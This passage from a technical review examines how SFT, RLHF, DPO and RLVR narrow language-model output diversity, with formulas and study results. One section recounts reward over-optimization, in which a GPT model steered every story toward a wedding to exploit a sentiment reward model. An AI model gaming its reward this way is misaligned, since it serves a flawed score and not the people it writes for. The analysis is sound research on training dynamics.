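With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low setting, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds don't change. In the table, A stays 2.5 times as likely as C at every β, so RLHF doesn't improve the odds of a good answer that the SFT checkpoint rarely gives against an equally rewarded answer that it gives more often.

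To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model finds unlikely. At β = 1, for example, C would need an extra 0.92 points to become as likely as A. They report that this increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. They changed nothing else in the training procedure, so the result supports their view that the target was a large part of the problem.

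### Stories that always ended in a wedding

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a small β magnifies its errors along with real differences in quality. If B's extra point in the table is a mistake, the language model still gives B 98% of the time at β = 0.2. Researchers call it over-optimization when a model's score keeps rising while its output gets worse by the standard the score was supposed to measure.

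While the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, a team there accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano thought the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and probably scored weddings much higher than other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring ending for any story.

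The wedding stories are an extreme case because the reward didn't depend on what the user had asked for. A reward model for assistants scores how well a response suits the request, so over-optimizing it is more likely to produce a separate stock answer for each type of request than the same ending for all of them.

### How DPO aims at the same distribution, and how it can miss

DPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If the reward equals β ln(*q**/*q*₀) + β ln Z, then the difference between two responses' rewards depends only on their probabilities, because β ln Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with the model's own log ratio. For a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, DPO minimizes

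−ln σ(*m*), where *m* = β [ln(*q*(*w*)/*q*₀(*w*)) − ln(*q*(*l*)/*q*₀(*l*))]

and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^−*m*) is the probability that a rater prefers *w*. If 73% of many raters prefer B to A, the average loss is lowest at *m* = 1, which is the difference in reward from the example. With enough judgements of every pair of responses, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. The loss on a single judgement keeps falling as *m* grows, from 0.31 at *m* = 1 to 0.007 at *m* = 5, whereas with the 73% split it rises from 0.58 to 1.35 over the same range. A model that memorizes its pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving further from the reference model, and β no longer determines where it stops. SFT has a similar problem when a model memorizes the single answer to each prompt.

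The loss also depends only on the two responses' relative probabilities, so training can lower both. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.5 and all others a combined 0.2. If training changes these to 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise tenfold and the loss improves, but most of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 paper on it by Razin and colleagues. In RLHF, the model would start to write these other responses during training and the reward model would score them. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the others are never scored.

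Neither departure necessarily reduces diversity. The probability that DPO displaces could move to one response or to thousands, so experiments are needed to determine its effect on diversity.

### The first controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues trained both their SFT and RLHF models from Meta's LLaMA 7B. They first fine-tuned it on summaries from a dataset of about 120,000 Reddit posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used PPO, with β at 0.05, to raise the SFT model's reward. The SFT checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference model for PPO, so any difference between the two finished models comes from the RLHF stage, though its preference data and its objective both contribute.

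To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries per post for 500 posts, sampling at temperature 1. They scored variety of wording with EAD, variety of meaning with embedding distance, and logical disagreement with an NLI score. They calculated each measure among the 16 summaries of the same post, and again among summaries of different posts, using one summary per post.

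The RLHF model's summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models' NLI scores did not differ meaningfully, which isn't surprising, since accurate summaries of the same post should seldom contradict each other. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were also less varied, but the gap was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues take this gap across posts as evidence that RLHF gives a model a style that it uses whatever the input.

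Best-of-16 sampling served as a control to separate the reward model's influence from that of reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes 16 summaries of each post, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without any further training. Across posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. GPT-4, which judged quality, also rated them above the RLHF model's summaries. Selecting for a high reward therefore doesn't by itself produce a uniform style.

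However, best-of-16 is a mild form of selection because it can make a summary at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas PPO has no such limit. Kirk and colleagues also used this control only across posts, so it doesn't show whether selection alone would have caused the much larger loss of diversity among summaries of the same post. Selecting with a reward model that consistently ranks one kind of summary highest would make those less varied too.

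GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. Tests of OPT, another family of models from Meta, showed the same tradeoff between quality and diversity at five sizes.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models on instruction following. For this task they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, also based on LLaMA 7B. They suspect that their diversity measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, don't work well on long responses, and the RLHF model's responses tended to be longer. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's SFT model may already have had low diversity before RLHF, because it learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model.

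The study is good evidence that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT, at least in summaries by models of this size. It doesn't show that RLHF removes more variety than SFT does, because Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with the SFT model and not with the base model.

### Whether the KL penalty protects diversity

The Conjecture researchers who compared the text-davinci models thought that the KL penalty should make RLHF less prone to collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. Two distributions with a small enough KL divergence must have similar entropies, so a model that stays close to a varied reference model stays varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal model does too, so it can't become deterministic.

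This guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.2, the optimum in the table still gives C a probability of 0.4%, but ten samples would all be B about 86% of the time. If the model collapses completely and always answers B, its divergence from the SFT checkpoint is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. At β = 0.2 the penalty for this is only 0.24 points, while the average reward rises from 1.3 to 2. The objective is 1.759 for complete collapse and 1.762 for the optimum, so it barely favors keeping A and C.

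For longer texts, the penalty does more to prevent exact repetition than sameness. If each of the reference model's stories has about 200 nats of surprise, a model that always tells one of them diverges from the reference by about 200 nats. But if 1% of the reference model's stories end in a wedding, a model that tells only those stories, in their original proportions, diverges by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the stories are. A penalty strong enough to prevent verbatim repetition could still allow every story to end in a wedding.

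The choice of reference model also limits how much variety the penalty can preserve. In the pet example, SFT cut the base model's effective number of answers from 3.4 to 1.2. Even a strong RLHF penalty anchored to that SFT checkpoint would only hold the model near 1.2, and it would discourage a return to the base model's variety.

Kirk and colleagues tested the penalty by training summarization models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A stronger penalty made the summaries less varied, both for a single post and across posts, and generally worse. The formula implies more variety for very large β, because the optimum returns to the SFT checkpoint, which was more varied. The models trained with a strong penalty had probably not reached their optimum.

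The penalty's own structure suggests a reason. It can be split into two parts:

−KL(*q* ‖ *q*₀) = H(*q*) + Σ *q*(*y*) ln *q*₀(*y*).

The entropy H(*q*) favors variety, while the sum favors responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. The two terms balance at the optimum, but if training raised the sum faster than the entropy, a larger β would push the model toward the SFT checkpoint's most typical summaries. This is a guess, and four settings on one task can't establish a general rule.

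Reinforcement learning on mathematics gave a different result. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.04, much larger than in the paper's main runs, delayed the collapse of training. But accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts, because the penalty kept the model too close to where it started.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the tradeoff arises because maximizing average reward pushes all the probability toward the best outcome and the KL penalty only counteracts this, so developers have to tune β to balance the two. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example above, with no KL penalty, this would give A, B and C probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

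### Raters who prefer typical text

So far, equally good responses have kept their relative probabilities. This changes if raters prefer whatever is more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward, apart from noise, as

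*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜ(*y*) + α ln *q*₀(*y*),

where *r*ₜ is the response's true usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and the reference model's probability stands in for how typical the response is. The optimum then becomes

*q**(*y*) ∝ *q*₀(*y*)^γ exp(*r*ₜ(*y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If A, B and C are equally useful and α and β are both 0.2, the exponent γ is 2. Squaring their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 66%, 24% and 11%. If β is 0.05 instead, γ is 5 and A gets 92%. The bias decides between equally useful responses, so it should matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good responses. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data would not remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would preserve it.

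To look for the bias in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and compared the helpfulness ratings with the log probability per token under a large base model. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with a similar uncertainty with GLM 4.5.

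The test supports a positive α but doesn't establish how much narrowing it causes. Equally correct responses may differ in usefulness, and typical text may also be clearer. The test also used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 200-token response, 0.57 per unit of the average is only about 0.003 per unit of the total. If the reward used HelpSteer's scale and β were 0.05, γ would be about 1.06. An exponent that small can still matter for long responses. If one response is 20 nats more likely than another under the reference model, its odds relative to the other would roughly triple.

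Typicality bias should also make preference optimization exaggerate whatever outputs were already most likely under the reference model. This may be true of text-davinci-003's sentimental rhymes but not of text-davinci-002's tendency to choose 97, because its base model didn't have that tendency.

### How much DPO removes after SFT

Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at different training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They had the models continue poems and scored diversity as the average embedding distance between continuations, expressed as a percentage.

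| Checkpoint | Diversity of poems | Share of the previous checkpoint's diversity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | |
| After SFT | 20.8% | 54% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | 48% |

SFT removed 24.6 points, compared with 10 for DPO. But DPO removed almost half of what SFT had left, so its smaller drop is partly due to coming later. The result is consistent with typicality bias, but it can't confirm that human raters were the source, because GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. The HelpSteer test doesn't show whether GPT-4o has the same bias.

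DPO had the largest effect in a study of storytelling. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared the checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and OLMo 2. The models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, all with at least 50 stories by people. Base models often produce something other than a story, so every request included the first 20 tokens of a different human story.

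Both SFT and DPO made the stories for a given prompt less varied in wording and meaning, while RLVR, which only OLMo 2 had, made little further difference. The main evidence against DPO is that two measures comparing all of a model's stories with the human ones fell much more after DPO than after SFT. One is recall, the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. The other is MAUVE, which measures how similar the distributions of model and human stories are overall.

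Recall and MAUVE can fall for reasons other than repetition. A model that writes varied stories in a polished style unlike that of Reddit users would score poorly on both. The human openings also affect the comparison, because they add variety that no training stage can remove and supply the beginning of the story, where post-trained models are usually least varied compared with base models.

These differences may explain why Khoriaty et al. and Yang et al. found a larger loss from SFT than from DPO in OLMo 2 7B. The branching factor that Yang et al. used measures the choice of tokens, while recall compares whole stories.

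*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) had already distinguished the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled setup, measured each step of a typical pipeline, and compared the results with some openly released models. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of diversity differently. Either kind can be high while the other is low. The wedding model could vary its wording but not its ending. Conversely, a model might pick one of ten plots with its first word and then always tell that plot the same way. Its token predictions would have almost no diversity after the first word, but its stories would still have ten different plots.

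### Variety that remains after DPO

Some of the base model's variety can be recovered after preference optimization. Peeperkorn and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the finished model and its base model at each token, considering only tokens to which the finished model gave a reasonably high probability. If the averaging were done over whole responses instead of token by token, and if the base model had been the reference model in training, the result would be exactly the RLHF optimum for a β twice as large. In practice, the method made the stories for a given prompt modestly more varied in four of the five models they tested, without making them less realistic. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity.

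Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. With these prompts, poems from Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint scored about 30% for diversity, nearly three times their score with ordinary prompts and about two-thirds of the base model's. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while for a distribution it is a varied list. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset (KL divergence 0.12).

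Asking for a list without probabilities can increase variety almost as much as verbalized sampling. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in the context, which makes it easier to avoid repetition. Verbalized sampling therefore shows that a model can still write other jokes after DPO, but not that it would give them in the base model's proportions if asked for one at a time.

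## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: narrowing among correct solutions

Many mathematics and coding problems, unlike jokes, have answers that a program can check, and RLVR uses this check in place of raters. The program gives every correct solution the same reward, however unusual it is, so the raters' preference for familiar text no longer causes narrowing. RLVR can still make a model settle on one correct solution and lose others, because it rewards only the solutions the model produces, and the model produces some far more often than others.

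### One update with group-relative rewards

PPO trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, and the language model learns from responses that do better or worse than the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the additional network and compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem.

In one update, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight. A program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The answer's advantage is

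*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantages, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. The updated model writes the next group of answers. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

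Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some later recipes for reasoning models, such as DAPO, drop it.

### Why the more common correct answer gains

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* works out how strongly this kind of training pushes each answer. Suppose the model has a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer, and turns the logits into probabilities *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ). (A real language model has logits for tokens, not for whole answers.) Raising *z*ᵢ slightly increases *p*ᵢ at the rate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and reduces every other probability *p*ₖ at the rate *p*ᵢ*p*ₖ. The average reward, Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ, therefore rises at the rate

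*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − average reward).

This is the gradient on the logit, and training changes the logit in proportion to it. The factor *p*ᵢ is there because the model produces answer *i* that often. Take a problem with two correct answers and one wrong one:

| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward minus the average of 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
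| Gradient on the logit | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

A and B are equally good, but A's logit rises five times as fast. After one step of size 1, A is 5.9 times as likely as B instead of 5 times, and because A is more likely, its logit also rises more than B's in the next step. B's probability rises a little at first, because the wrong answer is losing probability, and then falls. If training continues in small steps until the wrong answer is down to 1%, A has 96% and B has 3%. A model with 50% on A and 49% on B would earn the same reward.

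Sampling in small groups puts B at greater risk. If B has a probability of 10%, it is missing from 43% of groups of eight, and updates from those groups can raise A's probability but not B's. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of such groups.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls collapse inevitable, even when all rewards are equal and even with a KL penalty, but its formula doesn't support a claim that broad. If every answer were correct, every reward would equal the average and the expected update would be zero, so the drift toward A requires wrong answers to replace. The proof also covers only the objective without a KL penalty. With the penalty, as in RLHF, A and B keep their odds of five to one at the optimum. A β of 0.24 also leaves the wrong answer with 1%, but A ends up with 82.5% and B with 16.5%.

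### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

The paper's correction divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels the factor *p*ᵢ. In the example, the gradients become 0 for A, +0.8 for B and −0.8 for the wrong answer, so B catches up with A. In practice, the modified GRPO estimates the probability from how often an outcome appears in the group.

One test used a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one with 35 routes leading to it and the other with 7. With ordinary GRPO, the policy reached both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 routes almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. With the corrected version, it kept reaching both at similar frequencies, though it still used only a few of the routes to each.

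The language model tests used Google's Gemma-3 4B and HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some observations. Both methods had a KL penalty. On causal graphs, the trained model produced 44% of the valid answers with the correction and 16% without it. The shares were 90% and 32% on three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 9.5% on Boolean expressions. The correction did better than GRPO on all three, but the paper gives no scores for Gemma before training, so the results don't show how much variety GRPO removed. Performance also depended on the settings, and the correction's score on causal graphs fell from 44% to 26% when the group size was 32 instead of 16.

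The correction needs a program that can check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for graphs and for molecules, where the correction also produced more distinct high-reward candidates than an established method. It is harder for mathematics, where most problems have one right final answer. If the program compares only final answers, it treats all correct solutions as the same, and the correction does nothing to preserve unusual ways of reaching the answer.

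### Better single attempts, fewer problems within reach

Discussions of RLVR often conflate three claims: that it makes correct answers more frequent, that it removes rare correct answers, and that it makes the model a worse predictor outside the trained tasks. Pass@1 tests the claim about frequency. Pass@k at a large *k* tests the claim about rare answers, since it falls when a model stops solving problems it used to solve once in a hundred tries. Neither metric measures how well the model predicts other text.

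The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO directly from the base model, using the same prompt for both models in each pair. The trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

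Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with no KL penalty, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on another 821:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
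| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the drop in pass@256 came later. Contrary to the paper's summary, the trained model beat the base model at *k* = 256 on MATH500, an easier set, after 150 steps (97.2% against 96.2%), though it later fell to 95.4%.

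The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a GRPO-trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Reduced entropy explained only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better at large *k* but still did worse than the base model.

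Base models may reach some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time, and a base model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to hit it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and concludes that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had earlier checked by hand some solutions to the grade-school problems that each model solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance. Luck may inflate the base models' lead at very large *k*, but it probably doesn't explain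 all of it.

Later studies found the crossover in other models. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports it for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, but the base model scored higher with 64 attempts.

### Whether RLVR also adds solutions

A fall in pass@256 is a net change, so some problems can become solvable even as the score drops. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that the base model could solve became unsolvable.

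Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

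To test this explanation, they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Their version of the algorithm can learn from these problems because it gives wrong answers a negative reward. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A more refined method, which gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes, matched or beat the base model at *k* = 256 on all four benchmarks. On Minerva it scored 81.1%, compared with 80.9% for the base model and 72.4% for plain reinforcement learning. However, it lost some accuracy on single attempts. On another benchmark, OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, against 39.6% for GRPO. So whether rewarding correct answers makes a model lose rare solutions depends heavily on which problems the updates come from and when training stops.

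Another reply to Yue and colleagues was that their models had not trained for long enough. In 2025, a group that included Nvidia researchers presented ProRL, a recipe for much longer training runs, as a way to expand what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked that claim problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with the ProRL paper. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

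| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Chance alone produces some gains and losses, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But it should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain the Phi-4 figures but not the ProRL ones. Version 2 of ProRL still solved 93% of the problems its starting model had solved, often far more reliably. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, version 1 got 96% right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

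Reinforcement learning most clearly adds solutions on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds. Of the 48 problems that version 2 of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) began with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved none of 100 test puzzles of one type in at least 128 attempts at each, or at least 12,800 in total. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved no mazes with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts. RLVR brought its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%. A solution that never appears in thousands of attempts is new for any practical purpose, even though the starting model could in principle have produced it, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

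*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that RLVR first narrows a model, then expands it if training continues long enough. The runs with several checkpoints are evidence against this. In the runs by Yue and Chen and their colleagues, the losses grew with further training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO and saw its gains on one benchmark shrink from 13 problems to 5 while its losses grew from 22 to 61. How little of the task the model could do beforehand may predict expansion better than the length of training does.

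Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning (DAPO) with SFT, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems within 256 attempts, the SFT model 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%. On single attempts, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the SFT model 36.0%. Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of problems solved, while DAPO reduced it on four. This is unusually direct evidence about the training method, but the training text also differed, because SFT used solutions written by someone else and DAPO used the model's own. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

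### Several ways to solve one problem

Pass@k can't show whether a model has dropped B in the example, because A alone is enough to solve the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the different correct solutions to each problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced fewer after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms. It solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with a variant of GRPO. Replaying solutions during training reversed the collapse without making the model less accurate.

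The starting point of the comparison matters here too. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model through 275 steps of RLVR on 150 problems, with 320 attempts at each, and measured the share of workable types of operation that appeared among its correct solutions. The share rose from 18% in the base model to 54% at step 50, then fell to 25% by step 275. The base model's share was probably low because it solved few of the problems, and early training made many solutions common enough to observe. The later decline was not only due to the model solving fewer problems, since the share also fell from 94% to 65% on the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275.

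There is strong evidence that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent, although part of the improvement is in how the model presents them. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. There is also good evidence that RLVR removes rare correct answers during long training on problems that the model can already sometimes solve. This does not always happen, since early training can uncover solutions and a different choice of problems can preserve them.

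### Training without the KL penalty

As in RLHF, only the KL penalty favors keeping both A and B, but a small penalty doesn't seem to prevent the narrowing. Yue and colleagues repeated their GRPO run with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and got about the same pass@1 but a much lower pass@128, the opposite of the penalty's intended effect. This may be due to chance, since they had only one run of each kind, and the coefficient was so small that the penalty could hardly restrain the model.

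ProRL combines a KL penalty with periodic resets, in which the current model becomes the new reference model. After a reset, the penalty no longer pulls the model back toward solutions it has already lost. Chen and colleagues used no KL penalty in any run, including those that kept pass@256 at the base model's level. These experiments therefore don't show that dropping the penalty causes the loss of solutions.

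### Prediction outside the trained tasks

There is much less evidence on whether RLVR damages prediction in general. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ProRL and its starting model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model could solve, perplexity on Claude's reasoning rose from 8.76 to 14.91. It also rose on problems that only the starting model could solve, and fell on problems that only ProRL could solve. ProRL had therefore become worse at predicting another model's writing on some problems. But all of this text was mathematical reasoning, which is close to what ProRL trained on, and the comparison left out the great majority of problems, which both models solved.

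Outside mathematics, ProRL also lost more problems than it gained, 113 against 39 for version 2. This doesn't necessarily mean it got worse at predicting text, since a model can fail at a logic puzzle and still predict a news story as well as before. Low variety in the final answers is also a poor guide to how a model predicts text. During training, the entropy of ProRL's answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while the average entropy of its next-token predictions rose from 0.44 to 0.52.

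RLVR does not directly train a model to continue legal briefs differently, because it never rewards those continuations. But the same weights produce the briefs and the answers to the training problems, so a change in the answers could spread to the briefs. A KL penalty would offer only indirect protection, because it is computed only on the model's answers to the training problems. A direct test would measure log loss on news, fiction and forum posts immediately before and after RLVR.

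## The Olmo checkpoints: the same stages with different data lose diversity at different points

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 with two assistants that had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR on different data, and with several models that had gone through RLVR alone. All of them were trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used these checkpoints to test whether the loss of diversity depends on the training method or the training data. The two assistants went through the same three stages but lost diversity at different points. This is evidence against the view that one stage is always responsible, but the assistants differ in too many ways to show that their data alone caused the difference.

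### Three lineages from one base model

The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million prompts, with reasoning and answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | About 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | About 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
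| RL-Zero | None | None | About 105,000 prompts for each of four reward types |

The Allen Institute made Instruct's SFT checkpoint by training Think's SFT checkpoint, rather than the base model, on the Instruct data. Of the six RL-Zero models, four were trained with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mixture. The other two are later versions, labeled 3.1, that were trained for longer on mathematics or code. The RLVR runs had no KL penalty.

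Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, which covered summaries of news and Reddit posts, programming, mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, general requests, stories, and conversations on contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The main measure was the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores describe only the final answers.

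The low temperature made the base model's outputs less varied, with an average embedding distance 11% lower than at its recommended settings (a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7). That drop is small compared with the losses from post-training, but the check covered only the base model, so it doesn't show how the later checkpoints would compare at a temperature of 1.

### Where each lineage lost its diversity

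The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's −38 compares its SFT checkpoint with a base model two training stages earlier. In training order, diversity fell by 62 points during Think's SFT and rose by 24 during Instruct's SFT. Instruct's DPO then lowered it by 23 points, about as much as Instruct's SFT had restored, and RLVR lowered it by another 5.

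Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small loss of diversity during DPO to SFT having left little to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct still had but only 11% of what Think had. They also suggest that DPO makes only small updates to a narrow model because the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what the model would generate anyway. But at the start of DPO, every model is identical to its reference model, so the margin *m* is zero for every pair and the loss weights all pairs equally, however narrow the model is. The two lineages also trained on different preference pairs, which could account for some of the gap.

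The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT, DPO, RLVR | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | −37, −44, 0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60, −8, +6 | −9, −63, −3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | −63, +5, +1 | −10, −42, −9 |
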